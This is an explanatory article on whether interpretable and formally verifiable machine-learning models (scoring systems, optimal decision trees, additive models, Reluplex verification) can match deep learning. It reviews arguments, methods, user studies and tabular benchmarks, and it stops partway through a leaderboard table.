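# Can interpretable and verifiable models compete with deep learning?

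## What makes a model interpretable or verifiable, and what would count as competing?

In machine learning, a developer supplies examples and an algorithm finds the rule. The result is a model, a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a probability of default, a diagnosis or the next word. People can read some models line by line, and proof tools can check that some behave as required on every input they might receive. Deep neural networks, the technology behind today's chatbots and image recognition, mostly allow neither. People have long disputed whether the readable and checkable kinds can do the same work equally well, and much of the dispute depends on what they mean by "interpretable", "verifiable" and "competitive".

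### Training, testing and deep networks

A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm uses examples with known answers, such as ten thousand past loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. It changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so the developer keeps some examples out of training and measures the model's error on this test set.

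In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) points out that you can compute such a test score for any model from its predictions and the right answers, without knowing how the model works. Training and test examples also usually come from a random split of the same data, so the score doesn't measure how well the model works when conditions change. Lipton thinks people start asking for interpretability when the test score doesn't reflect the real consequences of using a model.

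A deep neural network calculates in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, suppose a node has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. If it receives 3 and 4, the sum is 2×3 − 1×4 = 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −2, and it passes on 0. Each step is simple arithmetic, but large language models are hard to understand because they have billions of weights and their individual nodes need not correspond to anything people have a word for.

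### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Cynthia Rudin, 2018) draws the basic distinction between black boxes and inherently interpretable models. A model is a black box if its function is too complicated for any person to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. An inherently interpretable model is restricted in form so that people can follow how it reaches each output. The right restriction depends on the field. A short list of rules suits a table of patient data, but a classifier that used only a few pixels of a photograph would not be useful.

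Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the training of such a model as a search, within some family of models, for the one with the smallest value of

average loss + C × interpretability penalty.

The penalty might count the model's rules, and C sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for a shorter model. The builder can also impose hard limits, such as requiring that predicted risk never fall as debt rises.

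A points score is about the simplest case. Here is one for loan default, with made-up numbers:

| Applicant's record | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last 12 months | +3 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +2 |
| Same employer for five years or more | −2 |

The lender refuses anyone who scores 3 or more. Suppose an applicant missed one payment last spring, owes 18,000 on an income of 40,000 (45%) and has worked six years for the same firm. She scores 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the lender refuses her. With debts of 15,000 (37.5%) she would have scored 1 and got the loan. She can work this out herself, and can object that the missed payment was the bank's mistake.

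A post-hoc explanation leaves the black box unchanged. After training, a separate method describes the model's behaviour, for example with a simpler model fitted to its outputs or a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the result. Our lender could replace the points score with a large network and use a second program to write the applicant a letter that lists her debts as the main factor.

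Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the black box everywhere, the lender could discard the black box and use the explanation. The two must therefore differ somewhere, and an explanation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches the outputs can be wrong about how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce the outputs of COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

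Lipton is more lenient about explanations given after the fact. He argues that people's justifications of their own decisions are useful, even though the process that produces them may have little to do with how they reached the decision. Explaining a model afterwards also doesn't reduce its accuracy. But he warns that explanations tuned to satisfy an audience can be plausible and wrong.

Rudin's argument proves that some gap exists between an explanation and the black box it explains, but not how large the gap is. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures it by turning explanations back into predictors and comparing their accuracy with the original model's. The gap was small on the datasets in that study. This is only partly reassuring because, as the study acknowledges, an explanation that spread its content over forty features would also score well,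 and no practitioner could use it.

### Three senses of transparency

Even among models that need no separate explanation, "transparent" covers several properties that do not always go together. Lipton separates three.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in reasonable time. The loan score passes this test. A version with 5,000 lines would fail, even though each line would be just as clear. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree twenty questions deep can have about a million endpoints, far too many to take in, but any one applicant answers only twenty questions. Lipton therefore allows two versions of the test, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction.

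Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the loan score, for example, the +2 stands for heavy debt. Lipton cautions that such meanings can be fragile. A linear model may give flu vaccination a positive or negative weight for flu risk, depending on whether the data also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. For deep networks, nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual training procedures will work on a new problem, although they work very well in practice.

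Lipton uses these senses to dispute the common claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they often need heavily engineered input features to approach a deep network's accuracy, and their parts then no longer have plain meanings. A long rule list or a deep tree can also be less transparent than a compact neural network.

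The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) perhaps oversimplifies the scheme by treating the senses as nested levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not require that, since a person could work through a network of four nodes by hand without knowing what the nodes stand for. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, takes a more useful approach and counts ordinary decision trees as simulatable only if their depth is capped. Without some such cap, an "interpretable" model that wins a comparison may be too large for anyone to read.

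### Proof over all inputs

A model is verifiable if someone can prove that a stated property holds over a whole set of inputs. The precise statement of that property is called a specification. For the loan score, one specification might be that the lender never refuses an applicant who has not missed a payment. Such an applicant does not get the +3, so their score is at most 2, which is below the threshold. The property therefore holds for every possible applicant.

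Testing gives a weaker guarantee than formal verification, and one that is inadequate for a system such as aircraft collision avoidance. If 10,000 random test cases turn up no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at the usual 95% confidence), and that bound holds only while new inputs resemble the tested ones.

Making a model readable is different from verifying it. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues' work on intelligible models for health care, in which a model trained to predict death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated asthmatics more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them lower priority. A doctor could see the asthma effect by reading such a model, but nobody had proved that a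 dangerous condition never lowers the predicted risk, and in this model one did. Reading a model exposes such a problem only if the reader checks the relevant part and knows enough to recognize what is wrong.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents the opposite case. It studies 45 neural networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and turns sensor readings on nearby aircraft into advice to turn or hold course. Given a network's equations and a property to check, the Reluplex tool searches for an input that violates the property. If it finds one, engineers have a counterexample. If the search finishes without finding one, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Each ReLU node either passes its sum on or returns zero, so a naive search might have to try 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly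 10⁹⁰. Reluplex temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU rule, repairs them as it goes, and splits into cases only where it must.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove, among other things, that the network's advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They describe such networks as "incomprehensible to humans", however, and the proofs cover only the properties someone specified, so they don't show whether the advice is good in other situations. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, meaning it never certifies a false property and always reaches an answer given enough time. That can take very long, because verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, as Katz and colleagues show, and no known method for NP-complete problems stays fast in the worst case.

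### The supposed trade-off

Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The best-known statement of this view comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which invited proposals for more explainable AI in August 2016. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It says the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, tend to be the hardest to explain, while decision trees are easy to explain but less accurate. At a meeting for applicants the next day, the programme's manager, David Gunning, showed a chart of accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end (Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016).

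Rudin reprints the chart, credits it to the call for proposals, and labels it "fictional". It is not based on data, and neither axis has units. She questions whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also objects to the assumption of a single fixed dataset. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The large gains came from using the models to find and correct faults in the data, and the most accurate final predictors were sparse models with meaningful features. She argues that interpretability raises accuracy in such projects.

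Gunning's slides label the chart "notional", so DARPA never offered it as a measurement. The two sides therefore disagree less about the chart than the word "fictional" suggests, and mainly about whether the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "inherent". Restricting a model's form shrinks the set of candidates, so the best restricted model can never fit the training data better than the best unrestricted model of the same family. Whether it does worse on new cases is an empirical question. Rudin and colleagues accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. But interpretability is broader than size, and they maintain that there is no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

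*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), however, reports that three physicists writing in 2018 about the Large Hadron Collider expected a trade-off between performance and interpretability whenever a neural network is involved. *Improving Explanations* (2026) still describes the question as contentious, partly because researchers lack an objective measure of interpretability. Without one, they cannot plot performance against interpretability.

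### What "competitive" can mean

A model is usually called competitive if it matches another model's accuracy on the same data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model, which sums one curve per feature. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so the black box ranked about 917 of every 1,000 such pairs correctly and the additive model about 900. That is a real but modest loss for the additive model. Such comparisons are only fair if both models are tuned carefully, and Rudin complains that journals and conferences reward large gaps, which tempts researchers to tune their own method well and the baseline badly.

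Two methods may reach the same accuracy even though one needed a hundred times the compute, meaning the arithmetic operations used to train or run it. A stricter standard for competing is therefore equal accuracy for the same compute. Interpretable models can do badly by this standard, because finding a short and accurate model is often a hard optimisation problem. Rudin says that trying every possible rule list, even for a fairly small dataset, might take a laptop until the end of the universe. But her group's algorithm CORELS found a provably best list for a Florida arrest dataset in under a minute, using theorems to rule out most candidates without checking them.

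The labour needed to build a model also matters. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* accepts Rudin's claim that interpretable models can usually match black boxes, but places the trade-off in the specialist work needed to build them. On that view, an organisation without such specialists faces a trade-off even when there is no mathematical trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, made a similar distinction for methods meant to make powerful AI safe. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing that lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method can meet only one of these standards. For example, a readable model that costs little to train but cannot hold a conversation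 is not performance-competitive.

In the loosest sense, a model competes if it is good enough for the decision at hand, and this is often the sense that matters to a hospital or a bank. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports on a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. Readable rules decide 93.5% of the 21,574 kidneys in the test set, and XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted decision trees, decides the rest. The average cost of the system's decisions is 9.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. Whether that is good enough depends on what the hospital gains when surgeons can check a rule and overrule it, which accuracy scores don't measure.

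The definition of "competing" has practical consequences. Rudin suggests a legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would forbid deploying a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. Under that rule, the 9.1% gap would let a vendor keep selling XGBoost. Her weaker proposal would require the vendor to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task and let the hospital decide whether the difference justifies using a black box.

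## How do interpretable models for tabular data work?

Tabular data have named columns, such as age, blood pressure and diagnosis in a table with one row per patient. Each column already means something to a person, so a model stays readable if it combines the columns in a simple way. It can add up points or curves, follow a series of yes-or-no questions, or apply a short formula. Researchers have used these forms for decades, but computers have only recently been able to find the best possible model for some of them.

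### Scoring systems

Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate stroke risk. It gives a patient one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. A panel of experts chose these features and points. For other scores, an analyst fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature a fractional weight, and then rounds the weights to whole numbers. Rounding can remove features that matter. For example, three features with weights of 0.4 each add 1.2 to the score of a patient who has all three, but each weight rounds to zero.

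Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid this by searching among whole-number scores from the start. Their method, RiskSLIM, looks for the score with the smallest value of

logistic loss + C₀ × number of features used.

The logistic loss is small when the model gave high probabilities to what happened. The points must be whole numbers from a small range, such as −5 to 5. If s is a patient's total, including a constant, the predicted probability is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). With a constant of −4, a patient with three points has s = −1 and a risk of 27%. C₀ is the penalty for each feature. If it is 0.01, a feature enters the score only if it lowers the loss by at least 0.01. The builder can also cap the number of features, for example at ten.

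With 20 features and eleven permitted values for each, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ possible scores, so the program cannot try them all. The logistic loss is bowl-shaped, so a flat plane touching it at one point lies on or below it everywhere else. Together, several such planes form a simple approximation that never exceeds the loss. The program divides the possible scores into regions, such as those that give diabetes two points or fewer and those that give it three or more. It uses the approximation to calculate a lower limit on the loss in each region, and discards the region if that limit is higher than the loss of a score it has already found. When no remaining region could contain a better score, the program has proved that its best score is optimal.

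On an artificial dataset with 50,000 rows and 20 features, a simpler version of this search stalled after 86 rounds and had a poor score after six hours. RiskSLIM came within 10% of the optimum in nine minutes and found the best score in under four hours. Ustun and Rudin say it takes only minutes on many real datasets. Proof that a score is optimal is useful even when the score predicts badly, because it shows that the builder's restrictions are the cause and a better search would not help.

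### Optimal decision trees

Decision trees are usually built with a greedy algorithm, which picks the question that best separates the cases, then the best next question within each branch, and never revises an earlier choice. This can fail badly. Suppose a machine breaks down whenever exactly one of its two valves is open. Neither valve predicts anything by itself, so a greedy algorithm finds no useful first question, although a tree that asks about both valves is always right.

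GOSDT (pronounced "ghost"), an algorithm by Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, searches for the tree that minimises

error + λ × number of leaves.

A leaf is an endpoint of the tree, where it gives its prediction, and λ is the penalty for each leaf. At λ = 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least one case in a hundred to be worth adding. In the valve example, half the cases are breakdowns, so a single leaf that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and its error rate plus penalty is 0.50 + 0.01 = 0.51. The tree with both questions has four leaves and no errors, so its total is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

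GOSDT also uses bounds to avoid trying every tree. Suppose the best tree so far has a total of 0.25, and the algorithm is considering a half-built tree with three leaves. Two are finished and already misclassify 23% of all cases. Even if further questions sorted the rest perfectly, the total would be at least 0.23 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.26, so GOSDT drops this tree and every tree that could grow out of it. The bound also includes errors that no tree can avoid, as when two patients have identical records but only one died.

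Different series of questions often lead to the same group of rows, and GOSDT finds the best subtree for each group only once. It turns a numerical feature such as age into yes-or-no questions, one for each possible cut-off. Some earlier programs left out cut-offs that looked useless, but Lin and colleagues constructed a small dataset on which leaving them out lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

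Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so GOSDT works best with a small or medium number of features, though it easily handles tens of thousands of rows. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal its tree might be. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up the search with guesses from a reference model made of 40 one-question trees. On two datasets about arrests and credit, GOSDT's trees predicted about as well as those from a commercial optimal-tree program and took less time to find.

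### Additive models

A points score gives the same number of points to everyone over 75. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with a curve, so that risk can rise slowly until 60 and steeply after 80. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, trace GAMs to the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani. For a yes-or-no outcome, the modern version with pairwise terms has the form

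s = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is a baseline, each f with one number is the curve for one feature, and each f with two numbers is a small grid of values for a pair of features. The same formula as in RiskSLIM converts the total s into a probability. A pairwise term can, for example, let age matter more for patients with heart disease, which separate curves cannot express.

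The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is a GAM that builds its curves from many small decision trees. As Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, the algorithm starts with the baseline and measures the errors. It fits a shallow tree to those errors using only the first feature, adds a small part of the tree's output to that feature's curve, and updates the errors. It does the same with each remaining feature, then returns to the first. Each feature's trees add up to a step-shaped curve, which the EBM stores as a lookup table. The algorithm repeats the training on different samples of the data and averages the curves to make them more stable.

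The standard EBM updates its features in turn, which matters when they are correlated. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared it with a version that always updates the most useful feature. On the COMPAS arrest data, the two had almost the same overall loss, but the second version showed little or no effect of race because stronger, correlated features had absorbed it. Its loss was also 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, although there were only 31 of them.

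The number of possible pairs grows quickly as features are added, and a table with 50 features has 1,225. A method called FAST fits the single-feature curves first, then adds pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error.

An EBM's prediction for one person is a short sum. Here is one for a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month, with made-up numbers:

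| Term | Patient's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.00 |
| Age | 78 | +0.45 |
| Hospital stays in the past year | 3 | +0.80 |
| Blood pressure | normal | −0.20 |
| Blood sodium | slightly low | +0.15 |
| Age and hospital stays together | 78 and 3 | +0.10 |

The total is −0.70, which gives a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.70), or about 33%. The baseline alone would give 12%. The contributions add up in s, not in percentage points, so adding 0.80 raises a risk of 12% to 23% but a risk of 88% only to 94%. This table shows the model's whole calculation, which a post-hoc explanation does not.

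### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits the data. The user picks the operations, such as addition, multiplication and powers, and a program combines them into candidate formulas. It keeps those that fit well for their length and alters them to make new ones. Given each planet's distance from the Sun and the length of its year, such a search could return Kepler's third law, T = a^1.5, where a is the distance as a multiple of Earth's and T is the year's length in Earth years. For Mars, a is 1.524, and the formula gives the correct value of 1.88 Earth years.

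The resulting formula can be the most readable kind of model, but only if a short formula describes the data, which is more likely in physics than in loan records. The number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with length, and two that fit the data equally well can make very different predictions outside its range.

### Finding a false lesson and removing it

A pneumonia study from the 1990s shows why additive models are useful. Researchers trained several kinds of model on patient records, and neural networks were the most accurate. But a program that learned rules from the same data rated asthmatics as low-risk, because the extra care hospitals gave them had improved their outcomes. The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients, since the networks had probably learned the same false lesson and perhaps others that nobody would notice.

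In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms on the pneumonia data. Asthma had its own term, so the builder can repair the model by setting that term to zero, or doctors can redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms. Either edit would probably not improve the test score, and might lower it, because the asthmatics in the test data received the extra care too.

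Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be a worse fix. The model could then learn the same false pattern from features correlated with asthma, such as a patient's medication, where it would be harder to see. Chang and colleagues warn that a GAM with no visible race effect can likewise hide racial bias in correlated features such as postcode.

They also found mistakes that came from data processing. In intensive-care records, an EBM showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Doctors often don't measure this in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. A GAM with smooth curves could not represent the drop and distorted the risk for patients with a range of values around 332.

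### When the curves mislead

A GAM's curves can mislead readers about the world when features are correlated. Suppose a table contains the same measurement twice, as x₁ and x₂, and the outcome rises by 2 for each unit of that measurement. A GAM could use 2x₁ and ignore x₂, or it could use 5x₁ − 3x₂. Both give identical predictions, but a reader of the second model would conclude that x₂ lowers the outcome.

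Near-copies of features cause the same problem. In *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) generated data in which three features determined the outcome, and one of the three was almost a function of a fourth. A GAM with the correct three features had a test error of 0.528. Replacing the near-copied feature with the fourth gave an error of 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs, so accuracy could not show which model was right. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several good models instead of one. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, some GAMs trained on the COMPAS data showed that a defendant's length of stay in jail affected the risk, while others with similar accuracy showed no effect.

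These models can also have too many plots to read easily. A table with 300 columns can produce 300 curves, which would take five hours to read at a minute each, not counting the plots for pairs of features. Pairwise terms also split a feature's effect across several plots. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals in which a reader needs one curve and seven grids to see how the time of day affects demand. The paper proposes models called CALMs, which replace the grids with separate curves for different situations, such as one for working days and one for days off. In its user study, people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from the grids, but only 25 people took part.

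### Can people use transparent models?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough test, four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

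In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly divided into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight features, and they saw either its numbers or only its prediction. The fifth group had no model. The four groups with a model received the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between them came from how the model was presented.

People who saw the two-feature model's numbers were clearly better at guessing what it would predict (p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand times). But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. Not following the model more closely made their estimates less accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model was better than the participants in every group.

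The researchers then tested whether people could catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's numbers corrected this price less than people with a black box (p = 0.003). People who saw all eight features and their numbers also did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices.

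A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave almost the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the transparent models disappeared. The fourth tested whether the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. Among 800 participants, those who saw the numbers corrected the mistake less, as before, but the difference was not significant when a message warned everyone that the apartment was unusual.

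The participants were members of the public using a linear model of apartment prices, so doctors using a decision tree might do better. Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people used explanations to judge which of two black-box models was more accurate.

The simplest explanation method worked best there, but *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* found no sign that showing fewer features helped. The task was different, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the apartment results.

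Transparency did help the researchers themselves in the apartment study. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they could read its $350,000 bathroom figure, and they note that finding such cases in a black box would have been much harder.

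## Do interpretable models match black boxes on tabular data?

Two cases, one about arrests and the other about loans, persuaded many people that interpretable models perform as well as black boxes on tabular data. Cynthia Rudin's group supplied the interpretable model in both.

### Arrests and loans

COMPAS can use more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. The rule list that CORELS found for a Florida county uses only age, sex and number of earlier offences. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences at any age. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. COMPAS and the list are each correct about two-thirds of the time there, compared with about 55% for always predicting no arrest.

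A 19-year-old man with no record falls under the first rule, and his lawyer can object that the list counts nothing against him except his age and sex. With COMPAS, the lawyer would have to guess what counted against him. The accuracy comparison slightly favors CORELS, because it was trained on the Florida records and COMPAS was not. But random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote) trained on those records were no more accurate than the rule list.

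In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home equity credit, each with 23 features, for a contest. Rudin writes that entrants were supposed to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Her team instead submitted an additive model with two layers. The first layer turns each group of related features into a sub-score, and the second adds up the sub-scores to estimate risk. The team reports 73.8% accuracy and an AUC of 0.806, against 73% and 0.80 for the best black boxes it tried.

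That is a tie rather than a win for the additive model, because on a test set of 2,000 applicants, chance alone would move either accuracy figure by about one percentage point. The same team also ran both models, and Rudin herself warns about badly tuned baselines in that situation. Still, the additive model doesn't have to be better, because the lender gives up nothing by using it if it is just as good.

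### Patients and families

Medicine offers a broader test, because many studies fit both a logistic regression and a machine-learning method to the same patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, collected 282 comparisons from 71 such studies. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate features.

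The reviewers sorted the comparisons by how well the original researchers had tested their models. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in AUC was zero. In the other 137, machine learning was ahead by 0.34 on a log-odds scale, equivalent to raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. Much of the reported advantage of machine learning in medicine therefore probably came from careless testing.

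The 95% interval around the average difference of zero allows a difference of about 0.03 in either direction for a model with an AUC of 0.75. The reviewers also counted single decision trees as machine learning, although people can read small ones, so the review compares logistic regression with all the other models rather than readable models with unreadable ones.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test, which social scientists ran as a public contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The organisers withheld part of the age-15 data and scored each entry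 on it by R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone.

The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four features: three facts about the mother, plus the outcome (or something close to it) measured at age nine. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better. Here too a readable model nearly matched the black boxes, though mainly because none of the models predicted the outcomes well.

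### Broader benchmarks

People tend to publish striking cases, so individual cases can mislead. Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of GAM, as well as linear models and decision trees, with five black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (a similar boosted-tree method) and two neural networks. They used ten classification datasets and ten regression datasets, where the model predicts a number instead of a category. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), the GAMs had competitive accuracy and scored better on six measures of interpretability, such as how few features a model uses and how smooth its curves are. However, twenty datasets are not many, and none of the black boxes was a pretrained foundation model.

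*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* is much larger, with 216 real datasets and over 700,000 training runs, but it includes no black-box models, so it can show which readable model is best but not whether any of them matches deep learning. Its "sixteen" methods are nine for regression and seven for classification, and some, such as the EBM, appear in both groups.

The benchmark is more useful for choosing among readable models. On the 137 regression datasets, EBMs and symbolic regression were consistently ahead, and simple properties of a dataset predicted which method would do well on it. On the 79 classification datasets, the ranking of methods varied, and the same properties did not help predict which would do well. A hospital that wants to predict a yes-or-no outcome would have to try several readable models. It should also expect some to train slowly, since the methods that search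 for the shortest model took much longer than the others.

Dimitriadis and colleagues did compare their model with black boxes. The model, CoGA²M, is a GAM with pairwise terms that builds each curve by adding up smooth pieces at three levels of detail. They ran it on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a public benchmark that comes with results for about thirty other methods. CoGA²M ranked 7th of 32 on both binary and multiclass classification and 11th of 29 on regression. They describe this as the top third of the field, which is true for classification but not quite for regression. They did not tune CoGA²M for each dataset, so tuning might improve its results.

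But CoGA²M includes a term for every pair of features, while an EBM includes only the most useful pairs, so on a wide table a reader could have over a thousand grids to inspect. Part of its accuracy may come from giving up the interpretability that people use GAMs for.

In their second experiment, Dimitriadis and colleagues didn't split the data at random. They cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset and used it as the test set, as if a lender had never seen applicants with middling incomes and middling debts. They used a search algorithm to find the region that a simple model trained on the remaining data predicted worst.

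They then measured how much R² fell from the ordinary test to the hard one for CoGA²M and for LightGBM, a leading boosted-tree method. CoGA²M's R² fell less on 18 of the 22 regression datasets they kept for the comparison. On concrete strength data, for example, it fell by 0.19, while LightGBM's fell by 0.46.

The average advantage was 0.25, but most of it came from two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, and the median was 0.12. The test covered only one kind of change, a gap in the data where the underlying relationship stays the same, and compared the additive model with only one black box. Within those limits, the results support a real benefit of smooth additive curves, which cross a region without data more sensibly than the step-shaped predictions of trees.

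### Predicting from a table held in context

All the methods so far fit their parameters from scratch to each new table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once, on millions of artificial tables, after which its parameters stay fixed. To predict a new patient's outcome, a hospital gives the network that patient's row along with a table of past patients and their known outcomes. The network uses the past patients' rows as context, much as a chatbot uses the earlier part of a conversation.

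Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe in *TabAbax* how one such model learns to do this. A program draws a random network of variables in which each variable is a random function of earlier ones. It picks some variables as columns and one as the outcome, and discards the table if the columns cannot predict the outcome. The neural network receives some of the rows with their outcomes, predicts the outcomes of the others, and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. TabAbax trained on about 35 million such tables, which took around 3,000 GPU-hours.

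To make a prediction, the network first relates the values within each column and across each row, then compresses each row into a list of numbers. In the last twelve layers, the new patient's list draws on the lists of the known patients, giving some more weight than others. The prediction therefore depends on something like a comparison with similar cases, but nobody can read off which features made two patients similar, because the calculation involves about 29 million parameters.

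Cheng and colleagues note that the known rows must fit into the network's memory, and that mislabelled rows can make predictions worse without warning.

### The TabArena leaderboard

The best current evidence on how black boxes compare with interpretable models comes from TabArena, a leaderboard that its maintainers update as developers submit new methods. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) started from 1,053 datasets in earlier benchmarks and kept only 51, after removing unsuitable ones including duplicates, images turned into tables, artificial data and datasets with leaks. It tried 200 random settings for each conventional method and allowed a method to combine the predictions from its best settings. This answers the complaint about weak baselines better than most studies do.

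TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. On each dataset, every pair of methods plays a match, and the one with the lower error wins. If a method's rating is d points above an opponent's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 400 Elo points means ten wins for every loss, a 91% win rate. The maintainers set the rating of a random forest with default settings to 1,000. Elo counts only wins, so a method that is always slightly better gets the same rating as one that is always far better.

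For this reason the leaderboard also gives a percentage gap in error. On each dataset, the gap is the difference between a method's error and the lowest error of any entry, divided by the method's error. The maintainers then average the gaps over the datasets. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90, its error is 0.10, and a gap of 20% means the best entry has an error of 0.08 and an AUC of 0.92.

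Cheng and colleagues reprint the leaderboard of October 2026, with 99 entries. Many methods appear several times with different amounts of tuning. These are the rows that matter here, with the best version of each method:

| Method | Elo | Gap, all 51 datasets | Gap, 13 regression | Gap, 38 classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
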